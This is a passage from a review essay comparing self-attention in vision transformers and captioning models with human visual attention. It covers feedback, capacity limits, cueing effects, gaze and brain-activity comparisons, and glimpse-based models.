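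This contrast is less sharp for a neuron with both bars in its receptive field, because its response already combines the two. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* notes that, in many studies, a weighted average describes how monkey neurons respond to several stimuli at once. But a neuron's response is a single firing rate, whereas a transformer mixes whole vectors. A neuron also has relatively stable connections to one region of the view, while a token can draw mainly on one patch for one image and on a distant patch for the next.

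The source of the gain also differs. In Reynolds and Heeger's model, the attended place or feature is an input that researchers set to match the instructions in an experiment. The model explains what attention does once the brain has directed it somewhere. A transformer calculates its scores from the tokens, so the same computation determines both where the weight goes and what effect it has.

### The case for feedback

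In the brain, signals travel both forward and from later visual areas back to earlier ones, and the backward signals can carry the bias in biased competition. Tsotsos has argued since 1990 that vision needs such guidance for computational reasons. To find the part of an image that best matches something it knows, a system with no hint of what or where that is would have to check every combination of places the object could occupy. The 196 patches of a standard vision transformer allow about 10⁵⁹ combinations, too many to check. Knowing what to look for makes the search vastly smaller.

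Tsotsos and his colleagues proposed a mechanism called selective tuning in 1995. Signals first pass forward through layers of units that cover larger and larger regions of the image. The units at the top compete, and the current task can bias the competition towards some of them in advance. The winning unit then starts a second competition among the units that feed it from the layer below, and the model shuts off the connections from the losers. This repeats down to the first layer. It leaves a clear path for the selected item and suppresses the zone around it, so its neighbours interfere less when signals pass forward again.

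In this model, selection begins at the top, after the first forward pass has analysed the whole image, whereas Koch and Ullman's network selects a place before any recognition. During the first pass, someone could therefore tell that a photograph contains an animal, and would need the return signals only to locate the animal precisely or examine its details.

A vision transformer has no equivalent of the downward pass. Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that it could at most have stimulus-driven attention. They also cite evidence that feedback and the viewer's task can affect salience itself, and that attention can influence which part of a scene people see as an object and which as background. If so, a purely feedforward network might not fully reproduce even the stimulus-driven part of human attention.

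Tsotsos's argument about combinations applies to a system that must find the best match in any possible image. A vision transformer does not try every combination. Each attention head calculates one score for every pair of the 197 tokens, or 38,809 scores, and training finds matrices that work well on ordinary photographs. These matrices may not work on an unusual image, but people do not recognise everything either. The argument is a good reason to expect a general-purpose visual system to use guidance, but it does not show that a feedforward network cannot recognise objects.

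The conclusion about stimulus-driven attention is better supported. An image classifier of this type receives only the image, so once training ends, the same photograph always produces the same attention weights. Zhao and colleagues say that only past learning shapes where the weights fall. But these weights need not follow salience, since training may favour something useful but inconspicuous, such as a camouflaged moth.

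### Two replies about feedback

Yamamoto and colleagues reply that vision transformers do have a kind of top-down connection. They compare the class token's queries to the brain's backward connections, and the values it receives to the forward ones. They accept that the class token sends nothing back to earlier layers, but argue that human attention may not need such feedback either, because the eyes move so often that signals may not have time to return to the primary visual cortex before attention settles. The class token's weights most resemble human attention in layers 9 and 10 of a 12-layer network, which suggests to them that feedback within the higher visual areas could be enough.

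By layer 9, the class token's query depends on everything the token has gathered in the first eight layers, so information about the whole image can direct the attention weights towards patches that contain a particular detail. A feedback loop that runs a fixed number of times can also be rewritten as a longer chain of feedforward steps, so the transformer's lack of backward connections does not by itself rule out the same computation.

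However, it does not give the network a goal. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, so nobody can use it to select the keys instead of the coaster. The likeness to human gaze is also weak evidence of feedback, since a saliency map can partly predict gaze without feedback. Yamamoto and colleagues' reply therefore weakens the objection about architecture, but the networks they tested still lack goal-driven attention.

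The reply is stronger for models that produce text, because a question can supply a goal through cross-attention and the models also reuse their own output. After a captioning model produces "the man is looking at", those words become part of the input for the next step and change its queries. Christian and colleagues describe this as a gain that earlier text applies to image features, and compare it to spatial attention scaling the responses of visual neurons.

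In Christian and colleagues' captioning models, the image encoder runs once, so the image features stay the same while the model writes the caption. The feedback loop changes only how the network uses them. Selective tuning, by contrast, would process the selected item again with less interference. Christian and colleagues also let the captioning task change the encoder during training, which they regard as a second form of top-down influence. They note that it differs from feedback in the brain in two ways. Feedback in the brain works within a single act of perception, whereas the changes from training are already fixed when the model sees a new picture. Feedback for spatial attention also affects one location, whereas training changes how the network processes the entire image.

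Text-producing models are therefore not limited to stimulus-driven attention. Mehrani and Tsotsos claimed this limit only for vision transformers without text. Text-producing models can weight an image according to a goal, but in the usual design they do not encode the image again to suit that goal.

### Limited capacity

People can miss things in plain view because they are attending to something else, like viewers counting basketball passes who missed a person in a gorilla suit. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

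The attentional blink, which Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell named in 1992, is a related limit that appears over time. In a typical experiment, letters appear one after another in the same place, about ten a second. People who have to report two targets often miss the second if it comes roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, but they usually detect it if told to ignore the first. The eye receives the same letters in both conditions, so the failure must come from what the brain is still doing with the first target.

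A standard vision transformer has no equivalent of either limit, because it processes every patch in every layer, and identifying one object does not delay its work on another.

Attention weights add up to one, which Zhao and colleagues list as a similarity with human attention, but this does not limit how much a transformer can process. The weights add up to one separately for each query, and each patch added to the image adds a query with its own weights. A patch with a low weight still goes through every layer.

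Transformers have different limits. In ViT-Base, each head returns only 64 numbers to a token, whether it mixes the values of two patches or all 196. Mixing can lose details, and objects that share features can interfere with one another, as they seem to when vision-language models search for combinations of features. Such a model might also fail to mention the gorilla when asked to count passes, but this would not show that it had run out of capacity, because it would have processed the gorilla's patches as fully as any others.

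Researchers can build networks that reproduce human limits more closely. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a model that reproduces inattentional blindness and the effect of a demanding task on the processing of irrelevant items. Its attention mechanism also made the model learn faster and recognise objects more accurately.

### Cueing effects without an attention mechanism

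Psychologists often infer limited capacity from behaviour, for example when people detect a target more easily where a cue has led them to expect it. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024), in *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, showed that this inference is unreliable. They trained convolutional networks to detect targets as accurately as possible, and the networks showed the same benefit from cues even though they had no attention mechanism, no feedback and no built-in limit on resources.

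In the cueing task, the target was a tilted line that could appear on the left or the right. A box also appeared on one side, and when there was a target, it was inside the box 80% of the time. Like people, the networks detected the target better when it was in the box. They also reproduced two other well-known effects, performing worse with more items in the display and better when a target appeared in a familiar arrangement of distractors. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares the networks with 18 people on each of the three tasks.

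The effects did not depend on the size of the network. If they had come from a shortage of resources, smaller networks should have shown them more strongly. In UC Santa Barbara's *AI learns to pay covert attention*, Eckstein interprets them as a consequence of trying to find the target as well as possible. He also notes that such effects appear in crows, archerfish and bees, whose brains are very different from those of primates.

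A cue can help an observer detect a target without improving what the observer sees. Suppose a target appears on half of the trials, and a box marks one of two sides as a cue. When the target appears, it is in the box 80% of the time. The observer scores each side by how much more likely the visual evidence is if the target is there than if it is not. A side with the target scores 3, and an empty side scores 1/3. The best strategy is to multiply the score inside the box by 0.8 and the other score by 0.2, add the results, and report a target if the sum is above 1.

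When the target is inside the box, the result is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 2.47, so the observer reports it. When the target is outside the box, the result is 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.87, so the observer misses it. The evidence from the target is equally strong in both cases, and the cue changes only its weight in the decision.

In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), Srivastava and his co-authors then examined all 1.8 million units in ten trained networks. Units in the early layers responded to either the target or the cue, and units in later layers responded to both. One of the mechanisms they found resembled the calculation above. They also found "location-opponent" units, which became more active when the cue and target appeared on one side and less active when they appeared on the other.

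The researchers looked for the same types of response in recordings from the superior colliculus of mice. The recordings came from *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022), which had reported that cues increased activity at the cued place and did not suppress it elsewhere. The new analysis found location-opponent neurons and some that a cue made less active. Both findings can hold, because an overall increase can hide a minority of neurons that became less active. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types*, the mice lacked one type of unit found in the networks, which was opponent for the cue but responded to targets on both sides.

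Chapman and Denison doubt that these mechanisms explain human attention in general, for two reasons. The first is that human attention is more flexible. The networks learned over many trials that the box and the target go together, whereas someone who learns that a hired car is blue can immediately start looking for blue cars. The second reason concerns capacity. In some experiments, a cue directs attention to one place, several patterns appear briefly, and a second cue then indicates with certainty which pattern to report. The second cue removes any reason to give the first one weight in the decision, yet people do better at the place the first cue indicated and worse elsewhere. Srivastava and his co-authors acknowledge that a convolutional network trained on this task would not be expected to show this effect.

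Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein (2026), in *A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing*, partly address the problem of flexibility. People heard an instruction such as "attend left", which was correct 80% of the time, before looking for a tilted line. Their detection rate was 10.2 percentage points higher when the instruction was correct. For a network that combined image features with a language model's representation of the instruction, the difference was 9.8 points. Direct instructions affected both people and the network more than indirect ones such as "ignore 3 o'clock". The result shows that a network can respond to a goal without an attention mechanism, as long as the goal is part of its input. However, the researchers trained the network on this task, so the result does not show that it could follow a completely new kind of instruction.

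*A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) tested a transformer with feedback over time on a task in which one of four patterns could change orientation. The model detected changes better at the cued place, and this advantage almost disappeared when the cue was right only 25% of the time and so gave no information. People and monkeys show the same pattern. But a convolutional network can also learn a cueing effect, so the effect alone is not evidence that self-attention works like human attention. The experiment with two cues would be a harder test, because a system that simply learns to make the best decision would not be expected to show the human pattern.

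### Attention as memory retrieval

If attention weights are not much like salience and do not divide up a limited capacity, they may have a closer parallel in memory. A query resembles a reminder, a key resembles the label on a memory, and a value resembles its content. Some psychologists explain reading in similar terms, using theories of cue-based retrieval. A reader who reaches "is" in "the key to the old cabinet is rusty" has to connect the verb with "key". In these theories, the verb provides cues, such as "singular noun" and "subject", and the reader retrieves the item from memory that matches them best. "Cabinet" is also a singular noun, so it partly matches and makes retrieval harder.

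The softmax produces this kind of interference automatically. Suppose the query from "is" scores 2 with "key" and 0 with the five other words before it. "Key" then gets a weight of 7.39/12.39 = 0.60. If "cabinet" scores 1 instead of 0 because it shares some features with "key", the weight on "key" falls to 7.39/14.11 = 0.52, and "cabinet" gets 0.19. "Cabinet" receives more weight because it resembles the verb's subject, and it doesn't have to stand out on the page for this to happen.

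In Lewis and Vasishth's influential version of the theory, each retrieval returns one item, which may be the wrong one, whereas attention in a transformer returns a mixture of items. A transformer also has exact access to every earlier word in its input, while people's memories of earlier words fade and get mixed up.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tested whether giving transformers an imperfect memory helps them predict how long people take to read each word. They trained small models with two or four layers on three collections of text. Some models had ordinary attention. In others, attention weakened with distance, or each layer could use only the last two, three or five words. In a third type, the words in between reduced the weight on earlier ones by an amount that depended on their content, as theories of interference would suggest. The researchers then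 measured how much each model's estimates of how unexpected words were improved predictions of reading times in six human datasets.

None of the memory constraints did significantly better than ordinary attention. Limiting attention to the last few words made predictions significantly worse in every setting. A constraint based on content ranked first in five of the six combinations of model size and training text. This favours interference over simple decay, but the differences were too small to be conclusive.

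This is only modest support for the comparison with memory. Ordinary attention already produces interference between similar items, which may be why adding more interference helped so little. The test is also indirect, because it compared reading times with the predictions of whole networks rather than with their attention weights. Models that predicted text better generally predicted reading times better (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.92), so differences in general language ability could account for much of the ranking. All the data came from people reading English. A similar test for images would have to compare a model's use of image tokens with how people recall a picture they have just seen.

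## Comparing model attention with human gaze and brain activity

Researchers usually compare a model's attention with human attention as they score saliency models, by checking whether its attention weights are largest where people look. The result depends on how they turn the weights and eye movements into maps, which of the model's many attention maps they use, and how they score the match.

### Making and scoring the maps

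Christian and colleagues tracked the eyes of 49 students as they viewed 200 photographs, each showing at least one person. Twenty-two students described the scene, and the other 27 described what someone in it was paying attention to. For each student and photograph, the researchers turned every fixation into a blurred spot, gave longer fixations more weight, and combined the spots into a heat map. Their captioning models produce a 14 by 14 grid of weights for each word. The researchers averaged these grids over the caption, enlarged the result to the size of the human map, and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

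A rank correlation compares only the order of places, from most attended to least. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, chose it because adjusting a single setting can make a model's weights more peaked or more even without changing their order. But a map that barely distinguishes one place from another can get a perfect score. The table shows an invented example with four places, A to D. The overlap score is the sum of the smaller share, human or model, at each place.

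| | A | B | C | D | Rank correlation with people | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | | |
| Even map | 0.253 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.247 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Sharp map | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

The even map has the higher rank correlation because its order is right, but the overlap score is higher for the sharp map, which gives the right share to the place where people looked most.

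Scores also differ in how they treat the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to place their subjects and viewers tend to look. One common score, AUC, is the probability that a place people looked at has a higher value on the map than a randomly chosen place. According to *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), AUC rewards maps that favour the centre. A variant called shuffled AUC penalises them because it takes the comparison places from fixations on other pictures, which also cluster in the centre.

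Researchers often report a model's score as a percentage of the agreement between people, which serves as the human ceiling. In Christian and colleagues' study, two students' maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.272 on average when they described someone's attention and at 0.248 when they described the scene. A model could exceed this ceiling. Suppose each person's map is a pattern that everyone shares plus random variation. If two people's maps correlate at 0.25, the shared pattern would correlate with each person's map at √0.25 = 0.5. A model that reproduced the shared pattern exactly would then score about 200% of the ceiling, so a score of 90% does not mean that a model is nearly perfect.

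Choosing the best attention head can raise a score in two ways, one of which is luck. If 32 heads had no relation to human gaze and their scores varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would still score about 0.10 on average. To avoid this, Christian and colleagues chose the best head using 160 of the photographs and scored it on the other 40, then repeated this until they had scored every photograph. For each of their two transformer decoders, the same head scored highest every time, and luck would have added no more than 0.003 to the correlation.

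The other problem is that even a head that reliably matches human gaze may not be typical of its network. If the best of 32 heads scores high, the network contains a map resembling human gaze, but the other 31 may produce very different maps, and the network uses them all.

### Early comparisons

Das and colleagues used mouse movements rather than eye tracking to record where people attended. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question about it, and asked them to rub the cursor over the parts they needed to see to answer, which sharpened those parts. The attention maps of the best question-answering network correlated with the human maps at 0.26, compared with 0.62 between people. Maps from a model trained to predict where people look when they have no task correlated with the human maps at 0.50, although they took no account of the question.

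Much of that advantage came from the centre of the picture. When the researchers left out human maps that resembled a simple blob in the centre, the gaze model's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best network's to 0.11. The network was slightly better at locating what mattered for the question, but both correlations were weak.

In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combined six measures of which parts of an image matter to people, including fixations and ratings of small patches. They compared these measures with maps from many networks for 25 images. Maps made with one family of gradient methods had an average correlation of 0.51 with the combined human measure, while maps from built-in attention modules reached 0.38. These modules were added to convolutional networks, so the result does not directly apply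 to transformers.

The mapping method accounted for 36% of the variation in scores, more than the design of the network (25%). The researchers also adjusted the blur of each set of maps to give the best match. A low score can therefore result from either an unsuitable mapping method or a difference between the network and people.

Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the regions matter for recognition. They flashed images for 200 milliseconds, dimming each one except where a network's map was bright. People recognised an image better with its own map than with a map from another image, and the gain was largest for the gradient maps that best matched the human measures. This supports, more strongly than a correlation does, the claim that the same regions are informative for networks and people.

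### Gaze during films

*Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) used films because people watching the same film tend to look at the same places at the same time. The eye-tracking data came from an earlier study in which 104 people watched a 77-second video made of 12 clips of people. Half the viewers had typical development and half had autism, with 27 adults and 25 children in each group.

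The researchers trained 36 vision transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers on the same 1.28 million photographs, using labels for half of the networks and DINO for the other half. They gave each network the video one frame at a time and treated the highest point on each head's class-token map as that head's gaze point.

For each pair of viewers, they calculated the median distance between the two gaze points over the video. They then arranged the viewers in an abstract space that preserved these distances as well as possible, with the overall human pattern at its centre, and measured how far each head was from the centre. The five best heads of each 12-layer DINO network were not significantly further from the centre than the typical adults (p = 0.10). Every other group was significantly further away, including typical children, all the networks trained with labels, and the saliency model GBVS.

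The difference between DINO and supervised training is convincing because both sets of networks had the same design and training images. The match between the best DINO heads and adults is less certain. A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two groups are the same, especially after a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes differences harder to detect. The measure also ignores direction, so a head could be as far from the centre as a typical adult but in a different direction.

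The 12-layer networks also had an advantage over the smaller ones, because Yamamoto and colleagues could pick the five best heads from 72 instead of 24 or 48. That cannot be the only reason the 12-layer networks did better, because in the 12-layer DINO networks the median distance over all the heads in a layer fell from the first layer to layers 8 and 9, then rose again towards the end.

The researchers repeated the comparison with recordings of 63 adults watching 200 longer film clips. The results were similar for dramas with human actors. The DINO networks differed more from people in cartoons, and still more in documentaries and nature films, most of which had no human characters. GBVS came closer to human gaze in the nature films, which suggests that salience influences gaze more when there are no people to look at.

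### Three kinds of attention head

Yamamoto and colleagues identified 24 face heads, 92 body heads and 28 background heads, which help to explain this pattern. The attention of the face heads matched human gaze most closely.

In three of the clips, the face heads' highest points were on a face 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the gaze of typical adults and 66% for that of typical children. These points were on the eyes about as often as adults' gaze was (42% against 43%), but on the mouth far more often (32% against 12%). The heads also attended mostly to the faces of other animals (85%).

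The networks had never received labels for faces, so this preference must have come from the photographs and the training method. The researchers found a human or animal face in nearly half of a sample of 1,000 training images. They speculate that DINO learns to detect faces because a feature present in half of all images is the most informative for telling images apart.

All the clips feature people, which gives an advantage to a system that finds faces. Yamamoto and colleagues reply that the attention heads must often have selected the same face as the viewers did, because earlier work had shown that choosing among the faces in a scene at random produces a pattern clearly different from adults' gaze.

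They did not always do so. In one six-second clip of two boys talking to each other, the adults' gaze switched between the boys four times, almost in unison. The face heads stayed mainly on the boy on the right, whose face was larger and turned towards the camera. The heads' balance between the two boys over time still correlated with the adults' at 0.425, so the heads responded to some of the same cues. But the networks processed each frame separately and had no information about mouth or head movements, which adults use to follow a conversation.

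### Four captioning models compared

Christian and colleagues examined which part of a model makes its attention resemble human gaze. Each of their captioning models has an encoder, which turns the photograph into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the caption. They combined two encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (long short-term memory, a type of recurrent network). The LSTM decoders use the kind of attention that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for translation. All the attention maps show the decoder's weights on the image, not the vision transformer's self-attention.

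The LSTM decoders reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling, compared with 47% to 74% for the transformer decoders. Both types did better with the convolutional encoder, but the choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of encoder. The selection of maps should have favoured the transformers, since the researchers could choose from 32 heads in each transformer decoder but had only one map from each LSTM.

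However, the LSTM maps were almost uniform. The researchers measured each map's spread as an effective number of patches, which is 1 if one patch has all the weight and 196 if all patches have equal weight. People's maps covered about 18 patches when they described someone's attention and 26 when they described the scene. The LSTM maps covered about 195, and the transformer maps between 91 and 148. The LSTM weights therefore ranked places much as people did, but hardly favoured one place over another. Because these maps are averages over a caption, the weights for single words may be more concentrated.

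The scoring method only partly explains the LSTMs' success. They also outscored the transformers on five other measures, although a map with the right pattern but very small differences in value can still get a perfect score on four of these. The fifth, the overlap score, does take sharpness into account. There, the LSTM's advantage was smallest for the convolutional encoder when the task was to describe someone's attention. When the researchers blurred all the maps by the optimal amount, every model's score improved but the ranking stayed the same.

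Christian and colleagues suggest another reason why diffuse maps might do well. People have to explore a new photograph to find what is worth describing, and a map that covers the whole image can account for some of these fixations. The models receive all 196 places at once, so they don't need to explore.

### Saliency models and the centre of the picture

The researchers scored several simpler predictors in the same way. One was a centre map, made by averaging people's fixations on the other 199 photographs, so it contained no information about the photograph itself. Another was the outline of every person in the photograph, drawn by human annotators. The researchers then removed the influence of the centre map from all the scores and recalculated the ceiling. The table shows the scores for each task as percentages of the human ceiling, before and after this correction.

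| Source of the map | Someone's attention | Centre removed | Whole scene | Centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 74 | 54 | 60 | 48 |
| Vision transformer, transformer | 57 | 52 | 47 | 36 |
| Itti and colleagues' saliency program | 37 | 35 | 42 | 41 |
| GBVS | 76 | 20 | 92 | 21 |
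| Spectral residual | 68 | 60 | 77 | 72 |
| Centre map | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Outlines of people | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |

For descriptions of the whole scene, the centre map did better than any of the four captioning models. GBVS did almost as well, but its score fell sharply after the correction because its maps were nearly identical to the centre map. The captioning models kept about 60% to 90% of their scores, so they contain information about the particular photograph.

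Christian and colleagues conclude that their best model captures something that purely stimulus-driven saliency models miss. Their evidence is good for the task about someone's attention, where that model beat all three saliency models before and after the correction. It is weaker for the whole scene, where spectral residual, a saliency model that marks parts of an image with unusual patterns of detail, scored 72% after the correction, more than any of the four captioning models. The comparison somewhat favours the saliency models, because the researchers blurred those maps to their best level but left the captioning models' maps unblurred. Even so, a simple measure of salience can match or beat learned attention at predicting where people look as they describe a scene.

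The finding that LSTMs do better applies to small models trained on the same captions, not to transformers in general. Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, in the last two rows, are vision-language models that also use transformer attention, but they have billions of parameters and were trained on far more data. Molmo's best head matched people better than either LSTM after the correction. The small LSTM and transformer decoders also differed in size and depth, which may account for some of the gap between them.

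### How attention changes with the task

People look at different things when they describe a scene and when they work out what someone in it is attending to. Christian and colleagues measured this change by correlating the maps for the two tasks on the same photograph. The correlation was 0.66 for people's average maps, about 0.75 for the LSTM decoders and 0.35 for the transformer decoders. The LSTM maps therefore changed less between tasks than people's did, and the transformer maps changed more. The LSTMs were closer to people on this measure, although the transformers showed more of the flexibility that goal-driven attention requires.

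Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested larger models without training them on gaze or on the tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it received 4,887 scenes with instructions either to search for something or to view the scene freely. Both models' predictions matched the fixations of people with the same goal better than those of people with the other goal. This held even when the target was absent, so the models were not simply pointing to the named object. A saliency map would give the same prediction for both instructions, so these results are better evidence of goal-driven selection than a high score on a single task would be.

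### Predicting brain activity

Christian and colleagues also compared their maps with existing functional MRI brain scans of eight people, using each person's responses to about 1,000 photographs. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. For each point on the cortex, the researchers trained a simple regression to predict the response to a photograph from the 196 weights in a model's map, then tested it on other photographs.

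Of the four regions examined, the maps predicted activity worst in the parietal cortex, where the researchers had expected the best predictions. Many scientists associate this region with ranking places for attention. The maps did better in early visual cortex and in the ventral and lateral areas, which respond to objects, faces and bodies. Models with convolutional encoders predicted brain activity better, and the choice of decoder made no overall difference. For gaze, the decoder had mattered more than the encoder.

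A simple measure of edges predicted activity in early visual cortex better than the four trained models' maps did, but the maps were better predictors in the other three regions. The maps therefore carried information beyond edges and contrast. The regression may have used information about what was in the picture, since a map that is bright wherever there is a person also shows that a person is present. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025), attention maps for particular brain regions did reflect what was in the picture. For one participant, about 80% of the highest-weighted pixels for two face-selective areas were on faces, and 61% of those for a body-selective area were on bodies.

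The parietal result is weak evidence that transformer attention differs from human attention. The people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph and reported whether they had seen it before, so they may have had little reason to rank places in it as someone writing a caption would. A fair test would require scanning people while they moved their eyes and described the pictures. Even a good prediction of the parietal activity would have shown only that the activity contains related information, not that the brain uses that information to direct attention. The same limit applies to earlier claims to have found a saliency map in the brain.

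### Training a vision transformer on human fixations

Researchers can train a network's attention to match human gaze. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned a standard ViT-B/16 on 10,000 photographs from SALICON, a collection of human attention maps made by having people move a mouse over pictures, which approximates eye movements. The training aimed to bring the network's attention-rollout map closer to the human map while keeping the final class token close to its original value. It changed only the attention parameters, about a third of the total.

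A second copy of the network had the same training, except that each photograph was paired with the human map for a different photograph. This can still teach the network general tendencies, such as favouring the middle, but not where people look in a particular picture.

The network trained on the correct maps matched people better than both the original and the control on all five measures. Knights then examined three human tendencies: to look more at people and animals than at other things, to look more at small objects than large ones, and to concentrate on a limited area. The first two rows of the table show the difference in attention per unit of area, on an arbitrary scale. The third row shows the spread of the maps in bits, where a lower number means more concentrated attention.

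| | People | Original network | Mismatched maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 |
| Spread of attention (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

All three measures moved towards the human values, but none closed half the gap between the original network and people. The gap in preference for people and animals shrank by about 14%, and mismatched maps produced half of that change. The gap in preference for small objects shrank by about 43%, which reversed the original network's slight preference for large ones. The gap in spread shrank by only about 10%. As an effective area, people's attention covered about 65% of the image, the original network's 87% and the retrained network's 85%.

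The human figure of 65% is much higher than the 18 to 26 of 196 patches (about 9% to 13%) in Christian and colleagues' study. Knights probably got a broader result because the SALICON maps combine several people's data and the two studies blurred and scaled their maps differently. The spread of "human attention" is therefore a fair standard only for model maps made in a comparable way.

Retraining did not measurably reduce accuracy. The results on ordinary photographs, distorted photographs and photographs of objects in unusual positions were between 89 and 243 times more likely if accuracy had stayed the same than if it had changed. Part of the training was designed to preserve the network's output, so this shows that a network can learn human-like attention while keeping its accuracy, but not that accuracy would hold up without that part of the training.

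A similar procedure failed with a convolutional network. The network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation of its maps with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights attributes the failure to the lack of a separate attention mechanism that training can adjust. But the procedure also made the maps differently, changed different parts of the network and gave the human maps less weight, so the cause is uncertain.

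Knights also considers the objection that the network merely copied the maps it was trained on, and replies that the preference for large objects reversed even though the network was never explicitly trained on object size. This is not a strong reply, because the human maps give more weight to small objects, and a network that moves closer to those maps will tend to do the same, whatever else it has learned. A better test would be whether the network shows a human tendency that the training maps do not contain, such as a change in attention when the task changes.

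Training can also produce larger changes. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) reports that after models of first-person video were trained with human gaze, people had looked at 68% of the models' ten highest-weighted patches, up from 42%. It also reports that the models performed better on their tasks, so in some settings human gaze may be useful for training as well as for comparison.

### Matching locations and matching mechanisms

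A match between where a model attends and where people look can show that the model has found information related to human gaze. For example, Yamamoto and colleagues compared training methods and found that DINO networks came close to adult gaze without any gaze data. A poor match can also count against a model as an account of eye movements, if the researchers chose the maps and scores fairly.

Very different processes can match human gaze equally well, including ones that don't explain how the brain selects a place. For scene descriptions, the centre map, which doesn't use the photograph, reached 94% of the ceiling, the same score as Molmo's best head. On the other task, the outlines of people reached 98%, although annotators drew them without recording anyone's gaze.

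Two models that agree with people on one kind of image can behave differently on another. Yamamoto and colleagues tested three recent deep networks trained on human gaze, and all three fell within the range of adult viewers for dramas, cartoons and nature films. Yet these networks did not highlight the odd item in simple displays, whereas the DINO face heads did. Dramas alone would have given the researchers little reason to distinguish the two types of model.

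A heat map of human gaze also leaves out the order of fixations. Someone who looks at a face, then a hand, then the face again sees each place more clearly in turn, and what she sees at one place can affect where she looks next. The map adds these fixations together. A vision transformer can produce a similar map in a single pass, without looking at places in order or changing how sharply it receives the image. Comparing sequences of fixations would test this difference better than comparing heat maps, as the missed switches between the two boys illustrate.

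To find out whether attention does the same job in both systems, researchers have to change where it goes and measure the effect on recognition. People recognise small details less well when they look away from them. Knights made a network's attention map more human-like by moving its attention towards the places where people look, and this had no measurable effect on accuracy. The changes were small, so the result does not show how a large shift would affect accuracy.

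## Models that process only selected parts of an image

Knights changed where a network's attention weights fell, but the network still processed every patch. Other models discard part of the image or never examine it in detail, so they test early selection in practice. Researchers call this approach hard attention, whereas a transformer's soft attention gives every patch at least a little weight.

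The main reason to drop patches is to save computation. With 196 patches and no class token, each attention head compares 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs of queries and keys. Keeping 49 patches leaves 2,401 pairs, one sixteenth as many. The total saving is smaller because most of a layer's arithmetic, such as computing the queries, keys and values, happens once per token. In ViT-Base, comparing and mixing tokens takes only about 4% of a layer's arithmetic at this image size, so keeping a quarter of the patches cuts the total about fourfold. That share grows with image size, since doubling the width and height produces four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs.

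### Models that take a series of glimpses

In 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced a neural network that processed an image as a series of glimpses. For each glimpse, it took crops of different sizes around one point and resized them to the same number of pixels, which kept the centre sharp and made the surroundings coarse. A recurrent network combined the glimpses and chose the next point. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that later models still have the same five parts: a way to turn a location into a glimpse, a network that extracts features from it, a memory, a rule for choosing the next location, and an output such as a label.

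Training a network to choose where to look is harder than training it to set attention weights. A crop that the network did not take has no effect on the output, so the error does not directly show whether that crop would have been better. Mnih and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different places and becomes more likely to choose those that lead to correct answers. Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *CanViT* that such models remained largely confined to simple tasks, such as recognising digits, until 2019.

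Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, describe a more capable system called AdaptiveNN. It works in a loop:

1. A network processes the whole image at low resolution and forms a first representation of it.
2. A second network estimates how much further looking would improve the answer. If the estimate is no higher than a threshold, the model stops and answers.
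3. Otherwise, a third network chooses a place.
4. A large network processes a small square of the image at that place in detail.
5. The model updates its representation and returns to step 2.

Raising the threshold makes the model stop sooner, so users can reduce its computation without retraining it.

DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer, reached 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet with 15.5 billion arithmetic operations per image. AdaptiveNN, built on the same type of network, matched that accuracy with 2.86 billion. The reduction was much larger for recognising speed-limit signs in road scenes, where AdaptiveNN reached about 90% accuracy with about 2.7 billion operations instead of 76 billion. A sign covers very little of a large photograph, so a standard network uses most of its computation on road, trees and sky.

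AdaptiveNN chooses its first detailed view after a network trained to classify images has processed the whole scene at low resolution, so it does not select early in Koch and Ullman's sense. This process is closer to Zelinsky and colleagues' finding that recognising blurred objects can guide the eyes.

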